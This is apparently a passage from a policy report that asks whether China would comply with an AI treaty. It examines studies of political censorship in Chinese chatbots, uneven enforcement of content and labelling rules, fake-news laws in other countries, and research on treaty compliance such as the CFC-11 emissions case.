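To pass, a model had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and avoid certain phrases, including "One China principle". A model that neutrally explained Beijing's position could therefore fail. A refusal also counted as a failure, so the benchmark gives no separate refusal rate. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did most of the scoring. The results are better read as a measure of agreement with Taiwan's position than of censorship.

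Ko's claims about language are weaker still. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models treated the two languages differently, but at least four got identical results in both, so the true number is at most 13. Ko also takes the Chinese models' lower English scores as a sign that their developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners, but ten questions are too few to support this. Even a gap as large as DeepSeek Chat's four questions would occur by chance at least one time in eight. Reporters Without Borders found almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

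Some pro-Beijing slant appears without any legal pressure. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that models learn from Chinese text on the internet, which includes a lot of state media. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) summarises research in which American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping and other authoritarian leaders but readily criticised democratic ones. Training data could therefore explain some of the slant in Chinese chatbots, but it would not make a chatbot delete an answer halfway through a name.

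Chinese chatbots also give censored answers in cases where Chinese rules may not require it. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in China, but Reporters Without Borders set its accounts' location to New York, and Ko accessed the models through a service for software developers. Companies may find it cheaper to build one censored model than to maintain two versions.

### Tighter enforcement or easier compliance?

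Chinese chatbots seem to follow the political clauses quite reliably, while unlabelled AI-generated clips are easy to find on Chinese platforms. This difference could arise even if Beijing took both sets of rules equally seriously, because the labelling rules are harder to follow. A chatbot company controls everything its product writes and can block a whole subject if in doubt. A video platform has to recognise AI-generated files that other people made, often with foreign tools and after somebody has removed the metadata.

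Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A chatbot that refuses a harmless question about Chinese history briefly annoys one user, while a platform that wrongly labels an artist's work as AI-generated may damage the artist's reputation and drive creators away.

Platforms have also censored political content for longer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photos and videos for sensitive material in real time. It also describes a weakness that scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more thoroughly a state suppresses dissent, the fewer examples its AI systems can learn from, so they may struggle to recognise new forms of dissent.

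A fairer comparison would be between two duties that each Chinese AI provider has: keeping banned political content out of its output and labelling that output. Both duties apply before anything reaches a platform. The evidence is thin but suggests that providers often label their output when they control it. OCPL found that AI services generally do so, although some sell versions without a visible watermark, and all three Chinese tools in the European upload test wrote AI metadata into their files. But compliance was far from complete, since the CAC found three ByteDance apps in breach of the labelling rules in April 2026.

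This suggests that ease of compliance explains much of the contrast. Beijing does seem to check the political duty more strictly before launch, when it can block a chatbot's release. After launch, it presses companies on both the political duty and labelling. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their content review and their labelling.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know how often each company breaks each rule and what happens when it does, but nobody outside the government has those figures. If regulators suspended a chatbot for one forbidden answer but sent a warning letter for a thousand missing labels, for example, they would clearly be enforcing the political clauses more tightly.

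The ease of compliance suggests that a Chinese developer could reliably follow a treaty rule about its own models if regulators tested those models before release. It gives less reason for optimism about rules that depend on tracing files after they have spread.

### Unequal breaches

Even good data on penalties could mislead, because a group that breaks a rule more often will receive more penalties even if enforcement is neutral. Suppose regulators penalise 10% of all breaches, whoever commits them. If critics of the government post 100 unlabelled clips and its supporters post 20, the critics will receive 10 penalties and the supporters 2. The critics would appear to face five times as much enforcement, even though every breach was equally likely to be penalised.

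Mosleh and colleagues found in a 2024 *Nature* study that a politically neutral policy against misinformation would have led Twitter to suspend Donald Trump's supporters more often than Joe Biden's. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Twitter later suspended Trump's supporters much more often, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was still true when politically balanced groups, or Republicans alone, judged the sites' quality. The study does not prove that Twitter was neutral, but it shows that unequal suspension totals alone are not proof of bias. The same caution applies to counts of prosecutions under fake-news laws in other countries.

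There is reason to expect non-state accounts in China to break content rules more often than state-affiliated accounts. In the Douyin study, 86% of trending videos from non-state accounts were entertainment or sensational material, compared with 25% from state-affiliated accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty of these entertainment or sensational videos broke a rule against fakery. Then 1,000 trending videos from each group would include 43 breaches by non-state accounts and about 12 by state-affiliated accounts. Regulators who treated every breach alike would penalise non-state accounts more than three times as often. Trending videos are not typical of everything that non-state accounts post, but the example shows how a large gap in penalties could arise without favouritism.

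Favouritism can also be hard to see if supporters post far more unlabelled clips than critics do, or if the two groups use different tools. ChinaTalk notes that clips from the American video generators Sora and Veo are popular in China, and satirists may rely on such tools more than patriots do. If so, platforms would miss more satire than patriotic content for purely technical reasons, which could offset a real political bias in the overall figures.

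### A study that could tell the difference

A study of matched clips could deal with most of these problems. Researchers would compare unlabelled AI clips that serve the regime with unlabelled ones that criticise it, and choose them so that they differed in little else. For example, two clips might show an invented high-speed train, which arrives early to applause in one and late and overcrowded in the other. The clips in each pair should match on:

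- the AI tool that produced them and whether the metadata is intact
- length, subject and how realistic they look
- the platform, the time of posting and the number of followers the account had

People who did not know how the platform had treated the clips would decide which ones served the regime. Researchers would then record whether the platform had added an AI notice to each clip, restricted it or removed it.

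The study would not have to be enormous to detect a large bias. Suppose that platforms remove 60% of the critical clips and 40% of the regime-serving ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of clips needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² = 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 94.1

That means about 95 clips per group, or 190 in all. Detecting smaller differences would require far more, about 390 clips per group for rates of 55% and 45%, and about 2,300 for rates of 2% and 1%. If several clips came from the same account, the total would have to be larger still, because a platform may treat everything from one account alike.

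Removals are hard to interpret, however. Chinese rules tell platforms to add a notice to an unlabelled clip, not to delete it, and a platform might delete criticism for political reasons whether or not it had a label. Adding labelled clips, both critical and supportive, would solve this. If labelled criticism disappeared as often as unlabelled criticism, the missing label would not be the reason. Testing whether a missing label harms critics more than supporters would take about 190 clips in each of four groups, assuming similar removal rates and a 20-point difference in the effect. A simpler option is to make the AI notice the main outcome, since platforms must add one to unlabelled clips whatever their politics.

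Researchers could post the clips themselves, which would give them the closest matches. But posting unlabelled AI content breaks Chinese law, and platforms verify their users' identities, so anyone who lent an account could get into trouble. Finding clips that other people had posted would be safer. The researchers would have to record them within hours, because if censors remove critical clips quickly, a search that begins a day later will find only the clips they left up.

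Finding enough clips would take a lot of work. In the European audit, checking 400 posts on sensitive subjects by hand turned up 29 unlabelled deepfakes. At that rate, finding 190 clips would require checking about 2,600 posts, and finding matched pairs would require many more. Critical clips would be the hardest to find, since ChinaTalk's writer rarely saw dissent of any kind. Mild complaints about trains, hospitals or schools might be the only criticism common enough to study, and platforms may treat them more leniently than attacks on the party's leaders.

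A gap would show that platforms apply the labelling duty unevenly, but not whether the CAC told them to or they were guessing what it wanted. If the study found identical removal rates of about 50% in two groups of 95, the true rates could still differ by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction.

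## What fake-news laws in other countries show

Until someone runs a matched study of Chinese platforms, older laws in other countries may offer the best test of whether governments enforce content rules selectively. Many countries have made it an offence to spread false information, and researchers have collected cases under these "fake-news laws" for years. If those governments punish falsehoods from their critics but ignore falsehoods from their supporters, it becomes more plausible that China also enforces its rules selectively, as its critics claim.

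### How widely the laws have spread

Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025), in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, found that 80 countries passed or amended laws against online misinformation between 2010 and 2022. They combined existing databases with their own searches of news reports, research and legislative proposals for 177 countries and territories. Only 16 countries passed or amended such laws between 2010 and 2015, compared with 75 between 2016 and 2022, including 17 that passed laws specifically about COVID-19 in 2020. The count leaves out countries that prosecuted people under older laws, such as Iran, which has jailed journalists for misinformation under its defamation laws.

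The study also counted what the laws provide for, by type of government:

| Type of government | Jail | Fines | Content controls | Administrative duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracies | 16 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 48 |
| Electoral autocracies | 29 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 90 |
| Electoral democracies | 16 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 38 |
| Liberal democracies | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Autocracies account for 74% of the provisions and 28 of the 32 content controls, which are powers to make someone remove or correct a post. These are raw totals, not adjusted for how many countries of each type exist.

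The reasons countries adopt such laws are less clear. Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed 57 English-language texts and recorded the explanations each gave. Scandals about social media platforms appeared in 26 texts, governments' wish to control information in 25, the popularity of the phrase "fake news" among politicians and journalists in 15, and Western influence in nine. These counts show what scholars believe, but they are not a statistical test, and the study did not compare the 80 countries that passed laws with the 97 that did not.

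In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), three researchers in Singapore, coded 409 laws, drafts and policies from 1995 to 2025 and scored them by how much power they give the authorities. Countries with less political freedom tended to give the authorities more power, but the correlation was only −0.35, so freedom scores account for about 12% of the variation.

Governments also borrow from each other. Kyrgyzstan cited British, French and German measures when it passed its own law, and Turkish officials have compared theirs to Germany's. When so many different governments adopt similar laws, passing one is weak evidence of a government's intentions, and the way officials use the law may be better evidence.

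### The claim that governments shield their supporters

The German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA) has studied how fake-news laws are used in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Its *Repression by Legal Means* (2024), by Mahapatra, Sombatpoonsiri and Ufen, draws on more than 200 cases from 2018 to mid-2023. The same researchers later raised the total to at least 239 in Development and Cooperation's *Fighting the weaponisation of anti-fake news laws*. In that article, they describe enforcement as "highly partisan" and write that government supporters accused of spreading disinformation are often shielded while critics face harsh penalties.

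Critics make almost the same claim about China, but the database cannot confirm it. The researchers coded only cases against people in civil society, mainly journalists, academics and activists, and give no figures for how often supporters spread falsehoods or what happened when they did. They also interviewed people who had faced charges. The researchers' claim may well be right, but it is their expert judgement, not something they measured.

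The GIGA study is stronger on how the cases work. In all six countries, politicians can file complaints against people who criticise them, much as in a defamation case. An Indonesian minister filed one against two activists over a YouTube video about his business interests in Papua, and the court eventually acquitted them. Fighting a case can take a lot of time and money even if it ends in acquittal. One Thai environmental activist had to attend court monthly for five years, and Walden Bello, a Filipino academic, expected to spend about $40,000 if his case reached the Supreme Court. Counting convictions would therefore understate how much these laws hurt critics.

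### Bangladesh: who filed the complaints

Bangladesh's Digital Security Act of 2018 made it a crime to publish false, offensive or defamatory material online. Anyone could file a complaint, even someone the post had not harmed, and police could make arrests without a warrant. In *The Ordeal*, Riaz (2024) compiled 1,436 cases against 4,520 people between October 2018 and September 2023, when a similar law replaced the Act. Police arrested 1,549 of them. Of the 1,534 accused whose professions Riaz could establish, 495 were politicians and 451 were journalists.

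Riaz identified the accusers in 859 cases. Activists from the Awami League, then the ruling party, filed 263 of these (31%), and police and other officials filed 254, so the two groups together filed 60%. Members of the main opposition party filed three. The Business Standard's *Politicians, journos prime targets of DSA cases in 5 years* reports that around 78% of plaintiffs had ties to the Awami League, but that is its share of only the 338 accusers with a party affiliation.

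Another 212 cases, some of which may overlap with these, concerned alleged defamation of politicians. The politicians' supporters filed 112 of them, and Awami League supporters filed all but five of those. Opposition politicians presumably attracted online abuse too, but their supporters hardly ever used the law, perhaps because they did not expect the police to help.

Riaz does not give the accused politicians' parties, so it is unclear whether any supported the government. The accused also included 54 government employees, 14 of them police officers, which suggests that a state job did not fully protect people. Not every case was political, since 172 of the 908 cases about Facebook posts concerned harassment or financial fraud.

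New cases fell from about 40 a month in 2021 to 21 a month in 2022. Riaz notes that the fall followed American sanctions on the Rapid Action Battalion, a Bangladeshi security force, in December 2021. The timing might mean that foreign pressure can restrain this kind of enforcement, although the end of the pandemic could also have reduced cases.

### Which cases get counted

Bangladesh also allows a rare comparison between an independent list of cases and an official total. The law minister told parliament that complainants had filed 7,001 cases by the end of January 2023. Riaz's list covers eight more months but contains only about a fifth as many cases. His team relied on newspapers, court documents, lawyers, victims and their relatives, and a newspaper is more likely to report a case against its own reporter than a case against a shopkeeper.

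This could make a large difference. Journalists were among the accused in 202 of the 1,436 listed cases, or 14%. If the list included every case against a journalist, their share of the official total would be only 2.9%. The true figure is probably in between. Similarly, journalists make up 29% of the accused whose professions Riaz knew but 10% of all the accused.

Some lists of cases deliberately include only critics or journalists. The Clooney Foundation for Justice's *New Analysis of Bangladesh's Digital Security Act Reveals Lessons for the Future* examines 222 cases against 396 journalists and finds that politicians brought 73 of the cases. This is useful evidence of how powerful people treated reporters, but the data cannot show whether reporters fared worse than anyone else.

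Court records are less likely to over-represent famous defendants. According to Prothom Alo's *Digital Security Act*, a tribunal in Dhaka had settled around 990 cases under this law and its predecessor by 2020. More than 450 ended when the court accepted a final report from investigators, which in Bangladesh usually means the investigators found too little evidence to prosecute. Many complaints were evidently weak, but these figures do not show whether weak complaints lasted longer against critics than against others.

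### Singapore: a complete record without the politics

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, or POFMA, has been in force since October 2019. It lets a minister order someone who has posted a false statement of fact to add a correction notice, if the minister thinks this is in the public interest. The original post stays up. By 1 July 2026 there had been 92 cases and 146 correction orders, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). Ministers had never used the Act to make an author or platform take down a post, though they had ordered internet providers to block some sites.

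These figures come from the government and cover every case, so they do not share the bias of lists compiled from news reports. But they do not classify recipients by their politics. The Diplomat's *Singapore's First Election Under the Fake News Law* (2020) classified the early orders this way. About two-thirds involved independent online media, and a quarter opposition politicians or activists. Around 85% of the posts portrayed the government's actions or policies negatively. The responsible minister called the pattern "an unfortunate convergence or coincidence".

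That breakdown is now old. The International Commission of Jurists' *Dictating the Internet* (2021) counted 83 uses of the law in its first two years, including orders to platforms and the blocking of websites. The same categories in the official table add up to 208 by July 2026. Some later orders went to critics. In 2023 the authorities ordered an activist, a lawyer, a former editor and two organisations to correct statements about the execution of a man convicted of a drug offence (Mothership, 2023).

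The pattern is suggestive, but Abbas and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not show whether ministers enforce the law selectively or a few people keep breaking it. Critics of a government may also make more false claims about it, just as some groups may post more unlabelled clips. Many cases also concerned public health, with COVID-19 accounting for 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023.

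The law's design may slant enforcement even if ministers are honest. The official who decides whether a statement is false may work in the government it criticises, and so have an obvious reason to notice it. A false boast about a government policy will go uncorrected unless a minister thinks the public interest requires a correction. Researchers could test for this slant by checking whether ministers also corrected widely shared falsehoods that flattered the government.

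### Russia: when the charges change

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false" information about its armed forces. The human rights group OVD-Info has counted at least 902 people prosecuted for anti-war statements, 285 of them under this law, according to the Russian news site Dosh. In one case, described in Dosh's *A resident of Adygea was fined for an anti-war video*, a court fined Igor Korotkov 800,000 roubles for posting a video called "Ukraine: Putin's Defeat" in a WhatsApp group about a rally in support of the army.

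OVD-Info was counting anti-war statements, so its total cannot show whether Russia also prosecuted people who spread falsehoods in favour of the war. Supporters of the war can still be prosecuted under other laws. In 2024 a Russian court jailed Igor Girkin, a nationalist former commander who wanted the war fought harder, for inciting extremism. But he had also insulted Putin, so his case does not show that Russia punishes its loyal supporters.

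The Russian record also shows that counting cases under one law can mislead. Russia.Post's *OVD-Info Releases Annual Report on Persecution in Russia* (2026) notes that, on paper, politically motivated criminal cases fell back to pre-war levels in 2025, but charges of treason, espionage and terrorism increased. OVD-Info has no useful statistics on treason cases because the state reveals so little about them. Cases of inciting terrorism or extremism rose by nearly a third, from 532 in the first quarter of 2025 to 687 in the first quarter of 2026, according to official data in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Political prosecutions in Russia rose by a third in early 2026* (2026).

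Fake-news prosecutions alone could suggest that Russia had become more tolerant, when it had only changed the charges. China may also be charging critics with other offences, which could explain why they are almost absent from the AI cases that its police and regulators publicise.

### Democracies misuse these laws too

The pattern GIGA's study describes is not limited to authoritarian states, since several of the countries it covers are electoral democracies. India's government tried to set up a unit with the power to identify false information about the government. The Supreme Court halted the plan in March 2024, and the Bombay High Court struck down the rules behind it later that year. Courts also struck down false-information offences in Indonesia in 2024 and Mongolia in 2025.

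These rulings suggest a difference from China, where Chen doubts that judges would narrow a vague speech rule. But such rulings are not limited to democracies. In March 2026 Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled a 2022 law that criminalised false information online, because parliament had passed it without confirming that it had a quorum. A written right of appeal is also a weak sign that courts will restrain officials. Abbas and colleagues found one in 70% of the laws and policies that let officials decide what is true, compared with 40% of the others. They caution that a right of appeal is of little use without independent judges.

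Enforcement in a democracy can also be very uneven for reasons unrelated to politics. South Korean police made about 16 arrests from 793 reports of sexual deepfakes over three years. In the first nine months of 2024, they received 812 reports and caught 387 suspects. The law had barely changed by then, but public attention had grown and the police had set up a task force. A foreign observer who saw only the earlier figures might have thought the authorities wanted to protect the offenders.

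### AI content rules outside China

Rules specifically about AI-generated content are much newer. Abbas and colleagues classify only about 4% of binding laws as "provenance regulation", which covers labelling, watermarking and identity checks, and countries adopted almost all of them after 2023. Several authoritarian or hybrid states (hybrids mix elections with authoritarian controls) have passed or considered relevant rules.

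- **Singapore** passed a law in 2024 that bans online election advertising containing realistic but false depictions of candidates. As worded, it covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. It would not seem to cover the video of the late prime minister Lee Kuan Yew that circulated before the 2025 election, since he was not a candidate.
- **Vietnam and Kazakhstan** passed AI laws in late 2025 that require labels on some AI-generated content. Both took effect in early 2026, so any enforcement record would still be short.
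- **Iran** considered a bill in 2025 that combined criminal penalties for false news with duties on platforms to check facts and add warning labels. The government withdrew it that July.

Abbas and colleagues examine how five laws or sets of rules work in practice, and the only labelling rules among them are China's. Even in China, they can tie only three named platforms to breaches of the Labelling Measures, all of them ByteDance apps penalised in April 2026. They searched mostly in English, so they may have missed cases elsewhere. For now, though, there is no good foreign record to compare with China's enforcement of its labelling rules.

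### From false statements to missing labels

Evidence about fake-news laws applies only partly to a labelling duty, because a labelling duty leaves officials less to decide. To punish a false statement, officials must choose whom to investigate, decide whether the statement was false or harmful, and choose a penalty. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that at each stage they are twice as likely to act against a critic as against a supporter who did the same thing. The critic is then eight times as likely to be penalised. If a missing label is obvious, the second stage leaves no room for bias, and the ratio falls to four. A clearer rule could therefore reduce bias without removing it.

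Complaints also matter less when a platform reads the metadata of every file. Bangladesh's law depended heavily on people who took offence, and few people take offence at a video that praises their country. A platform that checks metadata does not need complaints, so it could catch flattering and hostile clips equally often. But this advantage disappears when someone has stripped out the metadata, since the platform may then rely on user reports.

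Labelling rules are also of little use against dissidents. The usual remedy for a missing label is to add a notice to the clip, whereas a charge of spreading false information can mean prison. A government with harsher laws available has little reason to pursue its critics for labelling offences, so it could enforce its labelling rules quite fairly and still be highly repressive.

The foreign cases are therefore most relevant to the vaguest parts of China's rules, such as the bans on fake news and on harming the nation's image. They are evidence that Chinese officials use those clauses mainly against critics. They are much weaker evidence that officials would overlook a missing label on a state broadcaster's video, because none of these studies systematically counted what happened when a government's supporters broke the rules.

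## What the treaty record shows

It is hard to test directly whether selective enforcement of domestic laws predicts treaty violations, because the main studies of treaty compliance do not measure how evenly governments apply their own laws. They compare democracies with dictatorships, or one kind of dictatorship with another, which is a rough substitute because democracies have also misused fake-news laws. A few cases in which outsiders measured compliance independently are more informative, because they show who was cheating and whether the central government tried to stop it.

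### Dictatorships and the torture convention

The UN Convention against Torture, in force since 1987, requires governments to outlaw torture, take steps to prevent it and report on what they have done. Many dictatorships have joined it and continued to torture. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, studied 119 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996 and found that those that tortured more were more likely to join. By one measure, based on reports from the US State Department and Amnesty International, dictatorships with frequent torture ratified at a rate of 5.8% a year, those with occasional torture at 3.4%, and those without torture not at all.

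Vreeland's explanation is that some dictatorships allow more than one political party. People in these countries criticise the government more freely, and its agents torture those who go further than it will tolerate. The legal parties also press for concessions, and joining a treaty with weak enforcement is an easy one to grant. After adjusting for factors such as wealth, population and civil war, Vreeland estimated that a dictatorship with little torture one year had a 14% chance of practising a lot of it the next if it allowed several parties, and a 7% chance if it did not.

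The main weakness is the data, because a closed dictatorship may be better at hiding torture. Vreeland replies that torture intimidates people only if they know about it, and that researchers rarely have to correct old scores when new evidence emerges. The first reply would not apply to AI, because a government that secretly broke an AI treaty would usually gain nothing from publicity.

China does not fit the theory well. It is a one-party state, the type that should be least inclined to join, yet it ratified the convention in 1988. But it rejected the committee's power to investigate reports of systematic torture. Vreeland notes that many more dictatorships ratified the convention than accepted the optional articles that let the committee consider complaints against them. The provisions a government rejects may therefore be better evidence of its intentions than the fact that it joined.

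Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, give a darker explanation. The convention's members must prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory, so leaders who sign it and keep torturing have more to lose if they fall from power. Only leaders determined to stay in power would take that risk. By signing the treaty and then openly breaking it, they warn the opposition that they will fight to keep it. Signing is therefore a costly signal that they intend to break the treaty rather than comply with it.

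In a sample of 129 authoritarian regimes, those that later signed the treaty had torture scores between a third and a half of a standard deviation higher than those that never did. Signatories also stayed in power longer, and their risk of losing it at any given time was about half that of comparable non-signatories. Hollyer and Rosendorff warn against concluding that signing kept them in power, because tougher regimes may be more likely both to sign and to survive. When they counted ratifications instead of signatures, the estimate was no longer statistically significant, which is a problem for their theory because ratification makes the treaty binding.

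Their data also suggest that torture declined after governments signed. They argue this could happen because a discouraged opposition gives the regime less reason to torture. A fall in violations after a government joins a treaty therefore does not prove that the government has decided to obey it.

Courts may also affect whether a dictator signs a treaty. *Divergent Incentives for Dictators* argues that an opposition party can give a dictator reasons both to join the convention and to violate it, while effective judges discourage him from joining because they may enforce it. If the Communist Party controls China's courts, as Chen argues, Beijing has little to fear from judges when it signs a treaty.

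These studies are a good reason not to treat a signature as evidence of good intentions. But torture victims usually live in the country that breaks the convention, and other members lose little by ignoring the violation. A government that broke a limit on AI might gain an advantage over the other parties, so they would have a much stronger reason to look for breaches and respond to them.

### Do governments keep treaties because they ask for little?

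States comply with most of the treaties they sign. Some scholars, known as the managerial school, concluded from this that punishment is seldom necessary. They believed most breaches came from unclear wording, limited capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and that technical help and better information would usually solve the problem.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments choose which treaties to make and tend to choose easy ones. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Many treaties are shallow by this standard. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, limited missile launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

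In their model of a trade treaty, deeper tariff cuts require longer punishments for cheating. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100%. Each does best by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cuts, and the only deterrent is that the victim will stop cooperating for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even a permanent end to cooperation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

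The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and Downs and colleagues support their argument with selected examples rather than a systematic sample. World trade is one of their better examples. Countries had used sanctions only once under the old trade agreement, GATT, but when they negotiated deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also made retaliation against violators almost automatic. A government's good record with undemanding treaties is therefore weak evidence that it would comply with a demanding AI treaty that carried no penalties.

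*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) tries to measure how far countries that join a treaty are already willing to comply. It studies Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept this clause promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the clause restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not.

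Most of that gap cannot be credited to the treaty. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

Von Stein used a statistical model to separate the treaty's effect from governments' reasons for signing, including motives researchers cannot observe, such as a commitment to open markets. These motives accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that a standard method had attributed to the treaty. Signatories were still 13% less likely to impose restrictions in their first year without restrictions, but the treaty itself had almost no effect from the second year on.

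This evidence covers one article of one treaty, and the method is disputed. Beth Simmons, whose data von Stein had reanalysed, replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argued that a treaty can both attract willing states and restrain them, and that von Stein's estimate relied on strong statistical assumptions.

If von Stein is even partly right, a government's earlier conduct in the area a treaty covers is a good guide to whether it will comply. This is the best argument in these studies for paying attention to domestic AI rules. But the earlier conduct has to be similar to what the treaty requires. Countries that had lifted currency restrictions were already doing what Article VIII required, whereas labelling videos is very different from limiting a military AI system. China's pre-release chatbot checks are closer to what a treaty on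 safety testing might require, though they mostly test for political content.

### Some autocracies cooperate more than others

Mattes and Rodríguez (2014), in *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, compared types of autocracy using a large set of computer-coded news reports on dealings between states from 1990 to 2004. They expected a regime to cooperate more if its leaders were accountable to somebody, could not easily reverse policy and revealed more about how they made decisions. Single-party regimes, which resemble democracies most in these respects, cooperated more than personalist ones. The study's main weakness is that its measure of cooperation includes friendly statements and visits, so a regime could score well without keeping its promises.

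*Can You Trust a Dictator* (Chyzh, 2014) examined whether states comply with agreements as well as whether they sign them. Under "bossism", in which one person dominates a party-based regime, states were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies behaved much like democracies. Governments of all types were also less likely to comply when the other side was led by a boss.

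The implications for China depend on its regime type, which is an unsettled question. If China is still a single-party regime, its regime type gives little reason to expect it to cheat, but there is more cause for concern if Xi has become a boss.

Kudo (2025), in *A Forgotten Tie Between Democracies and Nondemocracies in Asymmetric Cooperation*, argues that less accountable governments can make some agreements easier when a state has to give up part of its autonomy. The more common view is that autocrats are more protective of their sovereignty than democratic leaders are. An AI treaty with intrusive inspections would test both views.

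Whether democracies cooperate more than other states may depend on the period. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) found that more democratic countries belonged to more international organisations over the whole period from 1816 to 2023, but the relationship held mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s. It has generally been absent since 2000. Membership is also a poor measure of compliance, because a government can join an organisation and ignore its rules.

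### Banned gas from eastern China

Regime type says nothing about who inside a country breaks a treaty. In one case involving China, air samples helped to answer that question.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow, because industry had made most of the early cuts before ratification and was willing to make them anyway. But some manufacturers had an incentive to cheat, because CFC-11 was a cheap and effective ingredient for insulating foam and the treaty banned almost all production of it from 2010. China had accepted $150 million from the treaty's fund to close its CFC factories.

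In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak the gas for decades, but those leaks should have been declining, so the most likely explanation was that someone had started making it again.

Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where readings rose sharply when the wind brought air from places emitting the gas. They combined these readings with weather models to estimate the location and size of the sources. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40–60%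 of the global rise. The rest may have come from places too far from any suitable station.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11. Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers across the country. In 2020, a court in Zhejiang province fined one company 700,000 yuan and sentenced its legal representative to ten months in prison.

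Park and colleagues (2021) used the same two stations and found that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 2008–2012 average of 7,200 tonnes.

Foreign exposure may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 began to fall one or two years earlier. Park and colleagues infer that production declined during 2017 and 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the world learned of the problem. But the fall in emissions is well established, because the measurements came from South Korea and Japan and did not depend on Chinese official reports.

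The case is less encouraging about the speed of detection. About five years passed between the start of the increase and its public discovery, even though the gas drifts across borders and scientists already had instruments to detect it.

### Pollution readings after automation

Chinese local officials also deceive their own superiors. The central government judges them partly on air quality, and for years they controlled the stations that measured it. In the early 2010s, the central government began replacing manual reporting with automatic monitors that sent it their readings directly.

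*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after cities automated their monitoring. Because cities automated on different dates, the paper could make 654 such comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no similar jump, so the air had probably not become dirtier overnight. On average, the old reports gave only about three-quarters of the true level (1 ÷ 1.35 = 0.74). Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

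Some of the increase might reflect differences between the old and new equipment. Automation also did not end the cheating. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into monitors to improve their readings, and a court later jailed several of those involved.

China's central government wanted accurate air-quality readings for its own use but objected to foreigners publishing them. In 2012 a vice-minister for the environment told foreign embassies to stop releasing their own data. The American embassy in Beijing had been posting hourly readings that often showed more pollution than the official ones.

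### Local evasion and central violation

The foam makers and local officials broke rules that Beijing had its own reasons to enforce. These were cases of local evasion, in which a company or local official breaks a rule without the central government's approval. In a central violation, the country's leaders, or an agency acting with their approval, break a treaty and use the state's powers to hide it.

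| | Local evasion | Central violation |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Companies or local officials | The national leadership, the army or a security agency |
| Who has to be deceived | The central government and other countries | Other countries, and often the country's own public |
| How the centre may treat outside evidence | As useful information about its subordinates | As a threat |
| What domestic penalties show | That the centre can and will correct breaches | Very little, because the violators control the regulators |

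Real cases can fall between the two. A central government may not have ordered a breach but may protect the company responsible because it values the company's work. It then has a reason to hide the breach from foreigners. Evidence that regulators excuse favoured companies at home is most useful to a negotiator in these cases.

If a Chinese start-up trained a model that violated an AI agreement and did not tell the authorities, this would be local evasion, and Beijing's control over Chinese AI companies would help its treaty partners. If a military laboratory trained the model on the leadership's orders, that same control would make the violation easier to conceal.

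### The Soviet Union under two treaties

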